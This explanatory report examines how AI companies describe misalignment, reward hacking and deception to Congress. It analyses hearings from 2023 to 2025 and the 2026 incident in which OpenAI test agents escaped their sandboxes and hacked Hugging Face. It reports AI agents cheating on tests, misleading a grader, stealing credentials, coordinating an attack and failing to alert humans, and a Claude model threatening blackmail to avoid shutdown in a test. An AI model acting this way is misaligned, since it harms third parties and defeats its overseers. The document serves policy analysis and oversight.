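# How AI companies describe unsolved technical problems to legislators, and why it matters

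## What misalignment and deception are, and how companies report to legislators

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, sometimes have to explain to legislators why a system deceived its testers or acted against instructions. They often say that the fault is an open research problem, which no company knows how to fix reliably, and that every developer's models have it (the industry-wide claim). Legislators rely on this explanation when they decide what a safety law can require, and courts may have to decide whether a company is liable for harm caused by a fault it could not fix. The subject became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing (AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

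### Why a developer cannot look up the fault and correct it

An ordinary computer program does what its programmers wrote, and when it misbehaves they can search the code for the line responsible. A large AI model has no such line because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no person chose. In one common form of training, the model produces an answer, a rule scores it, and a program adjusts the numbers slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, the developer has a capable model but no explanation of why it does what it does. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who compares the work to growing something rather than designing it.

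Developers therefore learn about a model by giving it tasks and watching what it does. A newer field called interpretability examines the model's inner workings directly, but it does not yet give developers a dependable way to find faults. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment (how well a model keeps to its intended goal), wrote in early September 2026 that auditing models was becoming really hard and would need new techniques.

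### Misalignment, reward hacking and deception

Suppose a landlord with several hundred flats hands all repair requests to an AI agent. The landlord wants working boilers, but training rewarded the agent for the share of requests it closed, because closed requests are easy to count.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. If the agent aims to close repair requests rather than keep the flats warm, it is misaligned, even in a month when every request it closes happens to be for a boiler that was repaired. The landlord would see nothing wrong in that month's results.

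Reward hacking is earning a high score in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend. Here the agent closes a request without calling a plumber, gets full marks under the scoring rule, and training strengthens the habit. Slides on the California State Assembly's website describe a real case, a December 2024 demonstration by Palisade Research in which a model facing defeat by a strong chess program hacked the files that held the board. In the July 2026 incident, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026), OpenAI's models searched for the answers to a cybersecurity test instead of solving it.

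Deception, which researchers call scheming, is a model knowingly misleading people while it pursues another goal. Suppose tenants complain of the cold, the landlord starts asking questions, and the agent logs a plumber's visit that never took place. The entry is deception if the agent had the information that no plumber came and logged the visit anyway to keep the request closed, but a mistake if it confused two addresses. An agent can also reward hack without deceiving anyone, for example by closing requests without sending a plumber and leaving the visit log blank.

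Much of the evidence that a model acted knowingly comes from the reasoning that many models write out before they act. According to Axios, one of the agents in the July hack noted that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond the intended task, and then continued. Such evidence may become scarcer. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming. In September 2026 he told a Senate subcommittee that researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in a way that was not entirely in English and that people could not fully follow (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

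### Fixing the model and surrounding it with safeguards

The landlord could ask the developer to fix the model by retraining the agent until it aims to get boilers working, even in situations nobody tested. Or the landlord could leave the agent unchanged, require a plumber's invoice and the tenant's confirmation before any request is closed, and stop the agent from editing the visit log. These are safeguards, a term that covers any measure that prevents, detects or limits harmful behaviour, whether or not the model changes.

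Safeguards block only the routes somebody thought of. For example, an agent that can forge an invoice can get past a rule that requires one. But companies can use safeguards without understanding the agent's inner workings. Restricting access, keeping logs and checking a sample of the work are old techniques that a company can adopt while the research continues.

In a single question in its letter, Casar's office asked OpenAI about both the model and its surroundings. It asked whether the models in the incident had the same safety training as OpenAI's public models, and what tools, credentials and network access they had. OpenAI told the lawmakers that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). These capabilities may limit the damage an agent does,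 but they don't make the agent better aligned.

Deception is hard to train out of a model. If the developer retrains the landlord's agent and lowers its score whenever a checker catches an invented visit, an agent that stops inventing visits will score well, but so will one that invents them only where the checker does not look. The developer cannot tell from the scores alone which of these agents the training has produced. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, attributes the difficulty of training against scheming to this deceptiveness. Apollo and OpenAI still tried such training on the production models o3 and o4-mini, using deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts.

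### What researchers mean by an open problem

An open problem is one that no known method reliably solves. A method may work on most of the cases researchers try, but the problem stays open because nobody can show that the method will work on the rest. For example, the landlord's invoice rule might stop nine in ten false closures without solving the problem of how to make the agent aim to keep the flats warm.

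Senators asked Hobbhahn at the Senate subcommittee hearing how anyone could monitor a model whose reasoning people cannot read. He replied that researchers had no reliable technical solution, and that training other models to interpret the reasoning seemed "very brittle". He still recommended independent evaluations throughout development, stronger monitoring in training, testing and deployment, and keeping models' reasoning open to human inspection. Calling a problem open means that researchers don't know how to solve it, but a company may still have failed to take useful measures that were available to it.

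### The channels to Congress and their legal force

The legal weight of a company's statement depends on the channel it uses and on who asked for it. A witness who wilfully gives false testimony under oath on a material matter commits perjury. Most statements to congressional committees are unsworn, however, and the main law on false statements in those cases is section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code. Violating it carries a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both, according to the *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress.

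Apart from administrative matters such as procurement, Section 1001 applies to Congress only in an "investigation or review" under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress, according to the statutory text on GovInfo. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual* explains that this wording dates from 1996, when Congress restored prosecutors' power to charge people who lie to the legislature, which a 1995 Supreme Court decision had removed.

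| Channel | Who chooses the questions | Must the company answer? | Legal risk of a wilful falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written testimony | The committee sets the subject; the company writes the text | Only under subpoena | Section 1001 in an investigation or review; perjury if sworn |
| Oral answers | Members of the committee | Only under subpoena | As for written testimony |
| Questions for the record | Members, in writing, after the hearing | Only under subpoena | Section 1001 in an investigation or review |
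| Reply to a committee's letter | The chair | Only under subpoena | Section 1001 in an investigation or review |
| Reply to individual members | The members who sign | No | Apparently none under section 1001 |
| Consultation submission | The government body that consults | No | Section 1001 appears to apply to federal agencies |
| Public report | The company | Congress has not asked | Possibly the law on deceptive practices |

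The part of a hearing that a company controls most is its written testimony. Senate committees seldom limit its length, and the witness usually reads out only a short version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Members then ask questions that their staff have often drafted. Some committees limit each senator to five minutes per witness until everyone has had a turn, which is little time to test a technical claim. Oaths are rare at hearings about legislation and more common at investigative ones. Section 1001 is also less certain to cover a hearing held to gather views on a bill, since such a hearing is not obviously an "investigation or review".

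A company can also decline to appear. Liu reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), the official page for that hearing, lists witnesses from a law school, an industrial security firm and two organisations that evaluate AI models.

Questions for the record let members question a witness again in writing after a hearing, and the witness has time to consult engineers and lawyers before answering. A committee needs a subpoena to force an answer. The Congressional Research Service writes only that witnesses "can" respond, while Research!America (2026), an advocacy group, writes that they "must" give precise answers. "Can" is the safer guide to the law, and "must" is better read as a description of what members expect.

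How much a letter from legislators can compel depends on who signs it. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* (2026) notes that members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. Greg Casar and 28 other members of the House nevertheless sent OpenAI 23 questions on 10 August 2026, with a deadline of 24 August. OpenAI replied on 31 August. According to Casar (2026), the reply referred the members to a conference talk, the company's own blog post and several outside reports, and left nine matters from the original letter unanswered, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission. Rep. Casar's office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) concludes that Anthropic, which had received a similar letter, failed to answer most of its questions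 fully. Casar set both companies a new deadline, which he again had no power to enforce. Because the signatories were not acting for a committee, the wording of section 1001 does not seem to cover a false answer to them.

Section 1001 applies more clearly to Hawley's letter to OpenAI. He wrote as chair of a subcommittee that was opening an investigation, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he put 16 questions to Altman and requested a wide range of documents. A separate law against obstructing a committee's inquiry also fits. It covers misleading statements and withholding documents, if the person acts with an improper purpose.

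A committee can follow a request with a subpoena, which creates a legal duty to comply unless a privilege or other legal justification excuses the recipient. Most House committees let the chair issue one alone, while nearly all Senate committees require the consent of the senior minority member. Wilful refusal is punishable by a fine and up to a year in prison, according to PolicyRisk. Committees generally prefer voluntary cooperation because it is quicker, although the Supreme Court warned in 1927 that volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete". The chair of the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Altman in November 2025 about OpenAI's dealings with foreign regulators, not about misalignment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025).

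Even where these criminal laws apply, Congress cannot enforce them itself. A committee may refer a case to the Department of Justice, which decides whether to prosecute. A prosecutor would have to prove that the speaker wilfully said something false. This would be hard to do for the statement that nobody has solved deception, because it is general and at least partly a matter of judgement. A witness who truthfully says this but leaves out safeguards the company could have used runs little risk of prosecution.

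Consultation submissions are voluntary and go to a government body, usually in the executive branch, though legislators may read them later. Section 1001 applies generally within the executive branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury*, so a company that knowingly misinformed a federal agency in a submission would appear to commit an offence.

Public reports include system cards, which developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and known faults, and blog posts about incidents. The company largely decides what these reports contain and when they appear, but the other channels depend on them heavily. In August The Next Web observed that every fact Congress was asking about had first appeared in a blog post from the company responsible. In a letter a month later, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) also drew on the work of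 outside researchers, who had found nearly 20,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an abandoned German website. But one of the letter's most pointed questions, why OpenAI had released a model that was harder to monitor than its predecessors, relied on the company's own disclosure. A false public report is not in itself a false statement to Congress, but Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at the September hearing, named federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive practices among the existing ways to hold AI companies to account.

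### The British contrast

In the United Kingdom, companies give evidence to select committees, the cross-party groups of members that examine government policy and public questions. On paper, these committees are stronger than their American counterparts. The Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them* reports that, after the 2019 election, Parliament claimed unlimited power to compel evidence from anyone within its jurisdiction but had no way to enforce this against a witness who defied it or gave false evidence. The House of Commons had formally admonished Dominic Cummings for contempt in April 2019, and within four months he was the prime minister's chief adviser. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Sir Malcolm Jack, a former Clerk of the House, said that the prospect of admonishment no longer frightened anyone. According to UK Parliament's *Privileges Committee publish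 further report on select committee powers following consultation*, the Commons Privileges Committee later drafted a bill with a maximum sentence of six months in prison, down from the two years it had first proposed, and left the decision to the House.

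## What AI companies have told legislators since 2023

A company that describes a fault to legislators as an unsolved, industry-wide problem may be making up to four claims:

1. Every developer's models have the fault.
2. Nobody can reliably fix it.
3. No single company is therefore to blame.
4. The remedy is therefore research, cooperation between companies, or rules that apply to all of them.

The statements that every developer has the fault and that nobody can fix it are claims of fact. Testers can check the first by giving each developer's models the same test. The second is harder to check, because somebody may have a method that others have not seen, and because people disagree about how often a method must work to count as reliable. The claims about blame and remedy are inferences that do not follow from the facts alone.

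Suppose every supplier's repair agent sometimes logs plumbers' visits that never happened, and no supplier can train its agent to stop. One supplier locks the visit log so that its agent cannot write in it, while a rival leaves the log open. If a tenant of the rival's customer then spends January without heating, the rival cannot excuse itself by saying that all agents log false visits, because it could have locked the log. To show that it is not to blame, a company also has to show that it used the safeguards available to it.

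An unsolved problem also does not imply a particular remedy. If nobody can stop repair agents from inventing visits, a legislature might pay for research, forbid landlords to rely on the agents in winter, or make suppliers compensate tenants regardless of what precautions the suppliers took. Between 2023 and 2025, AI companies asked Congress for measures ranging from compulsory licensing to voluntary testing.

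### 2023: requests for binding rules

On 16 May 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) shows that Senator Blumenthal swore in all three, as is the Judiciary Committee's custom, so perjury law applied to their testimony.

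Altman told the senators in his opening statement that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4, its newest model, before release, and that GPT-4 was more likely to answer truthfully and refuse harmful requests than any other widely deployed model of similar capability. He did not describe any particular fault. He was claiming that his company's product was safer than its competitors', which is close to the opposite of the industry-wide claim. He still called government intervention critical, and suggested that the United States might require licences and tests to develop and release models above a capability threshold.

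Blumenthal asked whether independent laboratories should publish scorecards on models' accuracy, like nutrition labels on food. In the official U.S. Senate record, Altman called this a great idea and added that independent audits were very important. He acknowledged that the technology was at an early stage and "definitely still makes mistakes". He thought users were fairly good at knowing where mistakes were likely, and said they needed to take responsibility for checking a model's output. But he worried that they would rely less on their own judgement as the models improved.

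The best-known exchange of the hearing began when Blumenthal read out Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs and asked for his biggest nightmare, and Altman talked about jobs. Marcus then observed that Altman had still not named his worst fear, and Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman started to say that "we" might cause significant harm, then restarted with "we, the field, the technology, the industry cause significant harm to the world."

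Altman corrected himself in the middle of a spoken sentence, so the correction is weak evidence. He widened the subject from his company to the whole industry, but he was describing a danger rather than a fault in any model, and he did not suggest that the danger was impossible to prevent. He also did not use the shared danger to excuse OpenAI. When Senator Durbin asked him about liability a little later, he said that companies like his "bear a lot of responsibility" for the tools they release, and that users and the businesses that build products on those tools bear some too. He had no liability rule to propose but offered to help the senators work one out.

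Marcus, who testified as a scientist rather than for a developer, said most plainly that the problem was unsolved. In Hendrix's transcript, he told the senators that even the makers of current systems "don't entirely understand how they work" and that nobody could remotely guarantee their safety. He therefore argued for something like a clinical trial before wide release, with access for independent scientists, and perhaps eventually an international research body modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

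Montgomery, by contrast, told the subcommittee, "These systems are within our control today, as are the solutions." She asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the uses most dangerous to people. Her request fits her premise, because there is little reason to regulate how companies build systems they already control. Her statement is the clearest exception to the pattern in these hearings, but it is weak evidence about misalignment because she was speaking about AI in general, did not mention models that pursue goals of their own, and represented IBM, which sold mainly to businesses.

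Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed the same subcommittee ten weeks later, on 25 July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by how soon he expected them. He placed the loss of control over highly autonomous systems among the long-term risks, which he called "at least potentially real" but too abstract and distant for direct legislation. He thought it might be best to approach them indirectly, by dealing with nearer risks as practice. He wanted the senators to concentrate on the danger that AI would help people carry out biological attacks within two or three years.

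Amodei then recommended that Congress require all new models to pass rigorous safety tests, both during development and before release. This went further than the promise seven companies had made to the White House a few days earlier to do some testing of this kind. The tests could cover a model's ability to escape control. He told the senators that, "given the current difficulty of controlling AI systems even where safety is prioritized", the standards might slow AI development substantially, and that a slowdown might be necessary.

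Amodei volunteered this sentence, unprompted by a senator's question or an incident, in testimony he had time to draft. It is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's considered view than Altman's remark about his fears is of OpenAI's. It contains both factual claims, at least by implication, because he was writing about AI systems in general, including those of companies that put safety first. Amodei concluded that a company unable to control its model might have to keep it off the market, a conclusion that could hurt his own business. He did not use the words "even where safety is prioritized" as an excuse, though they could serve as one because they imply that a careful company may fail as badly as a careless one.

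Amodei hoped that companies would respond by racing to be the first to safely deploy the next generation of systems. This resembles what regulators call a technology-forcing standard, which requires a result that existing technology cannot yet deliver and sets a deadline for industry to develop the technology. Amodei named no deadline, and the pressure would instead come from the prospect of being allowed to sell.

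Amodei acknowledged a weakness in his proposal. The science of testing AI was "in its infancy", he wrote, and it was not easy to find out everything bad a system might do without first releasing it widely. This limits the value of a test that a model must pass before release. He asked for public funding for measurement, mainly through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. He wanted this research alongside binding rules, and argued that it would make the rules meaningful. He also reported that Anthropic was piloting a process for telling other laboratories about risks it discovered, and thought many useful countermeasures would be simple to adopt once companies shared them.

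### May 2025: objections to prior approval

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. The hearing, officially recorded in the committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), was very different from his earlier one. The chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by attacking audits, risk assessments and testing regimes, and complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. The other witnesses were Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and the heads of AMD, which designs chips, and CoreWeave, which runs data centres.

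Cruz asked how much it would harm America's chances in the AI race to create "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process". "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied. He said that if rules prevented American companies from using the data, building the infrastructure or making the products they needed, people would use a better product from somewhere else. He was also nervous about standards "being set too early", and preferred that the industry work them out before a government body adopted them.

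Two years earlier, Altman had suggested licences for the release of powerful models, which are a form of prior approval. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* describes the hearing as a notable change of posture for some industry leaders, including Altman, and as a plea for a hands-off approach. The change is real, but "hands-off" slightly overstates it. Cruz had phrased his question in a way that made any form of approval hard to defend. When Senator Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough for now, Altman answered "No" and said that some policy was good. He added that policy could easily go too far, and that he had become more afraid of this as he learned more about how the world works.

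To explain, Altman said that people who board an airplane do not think about doing the safety testing themselves. Amodei had also used airplanes in 2023, as a model for compulsory testing. Passengers don't have to think about testing partly because the government certifies each type of aircraft before airlines may carry passengers in it. Altman's example therefore fits the system he had just called disastrous better than the one he was recommending.

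Smith agreed with Altman that "preapproval requirements" would slow innovation, particularly if individual states imposed them. But when Cruz asked at the end of the hearing about limiting state AI laws, Smith said it would help the industry if the federal government could lead on matters such as product safety and "pre-release reviews". The two answers are compatible if a review only informs the government, while an approval decides whether a company may release its model. Smith did not say whether he meant to draw that distinction.

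Senator Cantwell asked each witness to say yes or no to whether NIST needed to set standards. The other three said yes, but Altman replied, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." OpenAI was more positive about NIST in its written answers to Cantwell's questions for the record. It wrote that NIST could advance the science of evaluating models as they became more capable, give companies a common vocabulary for safety and security, reconcile different countries' rules, and help develop technical standards for agents. OpenAI thus conceded, as Amodei had in 2023, that work on measuring AI systems was unfinished. But Amodei had wanted better measurement so that the government could stop unsafe releases, whereas OpenAI praised its voluntary partnership with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body within NIST, as a good model for working with the government.

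### What OpenAI left out in 2025

In his prepared statement for the 2025 hearing, Altman said he expected OpenAI to build artificial general intelligence before the end of President Trump's term. He defined it loosely as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. He wrote that such systems would create new risks, and that OpenAI therefore tested its models relentlessly and led the industry in transparency. He did not mention misalignment or deception, although Palisade Research had demonstrated a model hacking a chess game to avoid losing five months earlier. OpenAI's written answers to the senators did not discuss these problems either.

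They came closest in OpenAI's reply to Senator Wicker about superhuman persuasion, an AI system's ability to change people's minds better than any person could. In 2023 Altman had told Senator Hawley that models' ability to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, and that some regulation would be "quite wise". Wicker asked what should be done to prevent superhuman persuasion, whether to ban it, and what OpenAI was doing about it in its own systems. OpenAI replied that its systems had robust guardrails and that it had designed its models not to "have an agenda". It referred him to the Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, but did not answer the question about a ban.

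Even if a company describes its intentions accurately, a legislator cannot tell from the description whether its model is misaligned. Wicker would have needed test results showing how often the models departed from the Model Spec.

Wicker asked mainly about political bias, so OpenAI had no particular reason to bring up misalignment. Senator Schatz came closer to that subject when he asked whether the board had a core responsibility to ensure thorough testing before release, so that models would not harm the public. OpenAI answered that it tested extensively and that a board committee oversaw major releases, but it did not say what the testing had found.

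Schatz also asked whether OpenAI still maintained the voluntary commitments it had made under the Biden administration. The company did not answer directly, writing that it "continues to prioritize" safe and secure development. When asked about separate commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, it wrote that it "remains committed to fulfilling" them. Legislators who plan to rely on voluntary cooperation have reason to notice that OpenAI directly reaffirmed only the Seoul commitments.

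### Hallucination: one fault and two kinds of answer

A model hallucinates when it presents false information as fact. This need not involve misalignment or deception, since the model may simply be mistaken. But hallucination is useful for judging how companies talk about unsolved faults, because the public was familiar with it and one senator asked two companies the same questions about it.

At the May 2025 hearing, Senator Klobuchar cited a New York Times report that hallucinations were getting worse. She asked which standards or metrics OpenAI used to judge the correctness of its training data and its models' output. Altman disputed the premise, saying that hallucinations were getting much better. He added, "We have not solved the problem entirely yet," and said complete accuracy was "still a challenge with these systems". He mentioned that OpenAI's models now cited sources but did not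 name a standard or metric.

Altman's answer contains a mild form of both factual claims. He described the fault as a feature of "these systems" and admitted that it remained unsolved. He also credited the improvement to the whole industry, saying that "as an industry" they had made remarkable progress. He told Klobuchar that users were smart and understood when to rely on a model. In 2023 he had expressed the same confidence but worried that people would check less as models got better. This time he spoke of worry as something in the past. He said OpenAI had feared that imperfect accuracy would cause a bunch of problems, but users had turned out to know what the systems were good at.

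After the hearing, Senator Markey sent OpenAI and Microsoft identical written questions. He noted that hallucinations could do great harm in assessing job applicants or in national security, and asked whether guardrails were necessary to prevent harm from the use or misuse of AI tools and what steps each company was taking. OpenAI answered both questions with the same sentence, saying it had "usage policies that are designed to protect against potential harms". This did not address hallucination, because usage policies tell customers what they may do with a product and do not make a model's statements more accurate. Markey's mention of misuse made this reply easier to give, but the heading and introduction to his questions were about hallucination.

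Microsoft used the engineers' term "groundedness", which means that the documents a model is working from support its answer. It described its work on Copilot Studio, a 2023 product that lets customers without programming skills build their own assistants. The team rewrote the model's standing instructions, which raised the share of on-topic questions that passed its checks from 88.6 to 95.7 percent. Further changes to instructions and filters raised the accuracy of citations from 85 to 90 percent. An assistant can also make fewer errors by refusing to answer more often, but Microsoft reported that the assistants declined fewer questions after the change, with the answer rate rising by 6 percent within a week. It also offered customers a tool that detects unsupported statements and can trigger a rewrite.

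Microsoft chose which product and figures to report, and the figures cover only questions within an assistant's intended subject. The assistant still failed on about one in 23 of those questions. Microsoft did not tell Markey that it had solved hallucination, but it described each safeguard, gave a measurement from before and after, and included enough detail for him to ask why the remaining failures occurred. A company can provide this information while a problem is still unsolved, so the difficulty of the science cannot explain OpenAI's reply.

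Markey also asked how the two companies would work with government agencies to remedy harm or errors caused by their AI, for example when a system gives someone wrong information about a public benefit. Microsoft listed human review of eligibility decisions, clear ways to report errors, audits for bias, and documentation that lets an agency trace a decision. OpenAI said that it solicited feedback and offered a secure way to report harms, and that "we don't decide how our models will be used by particular customers". OpenAI's answer also spreads responsibility, but to customers rather than to other developers. It matches what Altman had told Durbin about users in 2023, but omits his admission that companies like his bore a lot of the responsibility.

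### June 2025: Anthropic's blackmail test

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, made the clearest industry-wide claim about misalignment when he testified to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) distinguished misuse from accidents, by which he meant actions an AI system takes that its creators did not intend. He used one of Anthropic's own experiments as an example of an accident.

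Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4, then its most advanced model, to act as an assistant at a fictional company. It gave the model emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the executive responsible for the replacement was having an affair. In some versions of the test, the model tried to avoid being shut down by threatening to reveal the affair. "And it's not just Claude that does this," Clark wrote; "models from every major AI lab exhibit similar behaviors when tested."

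Clark deserves some credit for telling Congress about the experiment. He was writing for a committee concerned with China and controlled what went into his testimony, so he could have left it out, as Altman had left out misalignment seven weeks before. He also told the committee that the situation was extreme and artificial, and that Anthropic had not yet seen the behaviour in the real world.

Clark did not, however, say that the problem was unsolved. He wrote, "We can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China," but described no method for managing it. He did not say whether American developers had a reliable method or could only contain the behaviour with safeguards. If they did have a reliable method, it is unclear why all their models behaved this way in tests.

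Elsewhere in the same testimony, Clark emphasised how much developers differ. Anthropic had put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, which refused 4 of them. Two Claude models refused 13 and 12. He also wrote that every leading American laboratory had a published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities, and that DeepSeek had none. Clark therefore stressed the differences between developers when the comparison favoured his company, but presented them as alike on blackmail, where its own model had misbehaved. Both descriptions may be true, because companies already know how to train models to refuse dangerous questions. But he gave no counts for blackmail, so committee members could not tell from his testimony whether some companies' models resorted to it much less often than others.

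Clark asked for tighter controls on the export of advanced chips to China and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies. He also wanted Congress to invest in testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, including for "further afield risks like the blackmail example". Anthropic already had a voluntary agreement with the centre's parent agency, under which the company "retains full autonomy over when and whether to release AI systems". Clark did not repeat Amodei's 2023 request that Congress make release depend on passing a test. This may be partly because the committee's subject was competition with China, and his testimony does not show that Anthropic had given up the earlier position.

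In an addendum, Clark mentioned Anthropic's 2024 research on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a particular trigger sets off a hidden behaviour. Such research suggested that certain risks can be difficult to test for, which in his view "underscores a need for trust in AI model developers". This is an odd conclusion, because the developer's own tests can miss a hidden behaviour too, and its assurance is then worth little. Outsiders do depend on the developer to the extent that it sees more of its own model than a government tester does, but the difficulty of testing is at least as good a reason to give outside inspectors deeper access as it is to trust the company.

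The committee had a second chance to ask about blackmail in its questions for the record. In *Questions for the Record*, submitted on 10 September, Clark (2025) answered seven questions from Representatives Seth Moulton and Haley Stevens on military norms, DeepSeek, export controls, federal testing and the use of AI in government. None was about blackmail or misalignment, and Clark did not bring up either. He asked Congress to authorise CAISI permanently, but now described its task as testing for capabilities relevant to national security and no longer used blackmail as an example.

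The members and the witness share responsibility for that silence. Stevens wrote in one question that American models such as Claude "consistently refuse" malicious requests about biological weapons. Clark repeated the figures from June, which show the Claude models refusing about half of the 24 test questions, but did not point out that they contradicted her. He came closest to discussing the control problem in his reply to Moulton, who had asked which norms on the military use of AI should be non-negotiable. Clark wanted a human in the loop for high-risk decisions, and in the military case he justified this by citing "the present state of the technology's development".

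### The statements compared

| Speaker and date | What prompted the statement | Do all developers have the fault? | Is there no reliable fix? | Remedy sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | A question about his biggest nightmare | Shared danger, no specific fault | Not addressed | Licences and tests above a capability threshold |
| Montgomery, May 2023 | Her own opening statement | Not addressed | Solutions "within our control" | Rules for risky uses |
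| Amodei, July 2023 | His own written testimony | Yes, by implication | Yes, for control of AI | Compulsory tests, even at the cost of a slowdown; research on measurement |
| Altman, May 2025, on hallucination | A question about metrics | Yes, by implication | Not solved "entirely" | None specific to hallucination |
| Microsoft, 2025, on hallucination | Written questions from Markey | Not addressed | Partial improvement, with figures | Risk-based guardrails |
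| Clark, June 2025 | His own written testimony | Yes, explicitly | No: "we can manage it at home" | Federal testing; export controls |
| Clark, September 2025 | Written questions on China, the military and federal use | Not addressed | Not addressed | Permanent authorisation of CAISI; export controls |

Nobody in the table explicitly told legislators that a company was free of blame because its competitors had the same fault. A listener might infer this from Clark's sentence about every major laboratory, but Clark did not say it. No company witness explicitly said, in a single argument about misalignment, both that the whole industry has the problem and that nobody has a fix. Amodei came closest, and he used the argument to ask for stricter rules.

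The most direct statements that the problem is unsolved came from people outside the companies. Marcus made one in 2023, and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made another at the September 2026 Senate hearing.

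## How OpenAI and Anthropic explained the July 2026 hacking incidents

From 2023 to 2025, company witnesses talked about future dangers, everyday errors and staged tests. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to explain why their models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Both published long accounts, and members of Congress sent both companies written questions. Readers can therefore see how much each company attributed to the state of the science and how much to its own decisions.

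### What OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers in a version with more safeguards, also took part.

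Agents that got stuck went looking for the answers. From 8 July they reached the internet through flaws in a shared software service, which they also used as a makeshift message board to share discoveries. They identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the solutions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Casar, summarising the published reports, said that roughly 1,200 agents coordinated on the board and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

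The attack did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), posted on 26 August, that most of the agents had already obtained the answer by cheating. Some had read about the test online and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answer, but OpenAI's version did not. Agents sometimes tried to mislead the automated grader about their methods, so the case involves deception as well as reward hacking. OpenAI added in a technical report published the same day that it had seen little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. A few agents refused to join in, and one called the others' conduct "clearly unethical" in its reasoning, but, as Casar pointed out, none of them alerted a human.

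### The sentences that spread the fault

OpenAI said little at first. On 24 July a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the incident was unprecedented and marked "an important moment for AI safety". The company gave a fuller explanation a month later in the report and the post.

In the report, OpenAI described reward hacking as "a long-standing problem for the AI research community" that was present "in all current frontier LLMs", meaning the most capable language models of every developer, and said the lessons extended to the entire AI industry. In the post, it called the incident a "warning shot" for "us and for the world". Kai Chen, who runs OpenAI's alignment research team, said "It's not something you can solve overnight" and that OpenAI had been tracking some of the challenges for a very long time, according to NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

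Together, these statements make both factual claims, that every developer's models have the fault and that nobody can yet reliably fix it. But OpenAI made the first claim about reward hacking, which is a very broad category. OpenAI said the vast majority of the cheating it saw consisted of finding answers on public websites or in the version history of a piece of code. Looking up an answer and breaking into another company to get one both count as reward hacking, so a legislator who learns that all models do it has learned little about how many would do what these agents did.

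Anthropic later ran a small test of this, putting eight of its production models through a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. In an assessment published in September, it reported that none of them attacked, while a model it had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38 percent of runs. The result suggests that the amount of cheating a developer rewards in training, which the developer partly controls, affects whether a model attacks. However, a company's simulated test of its own models is not strong evidence about real behaviour.

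Describing the problem as old helps a company argue that it is hard to remove, but also makes it hard to claim that the company did not expect it. In the 10 August letter from Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress had asked whether OpenAI anticipated that a model might cheat on the test instead of solving it. OpenAI's report comes close to answering by citing the company's own research from a decade earlier, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race.

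### The "outlier scenario"

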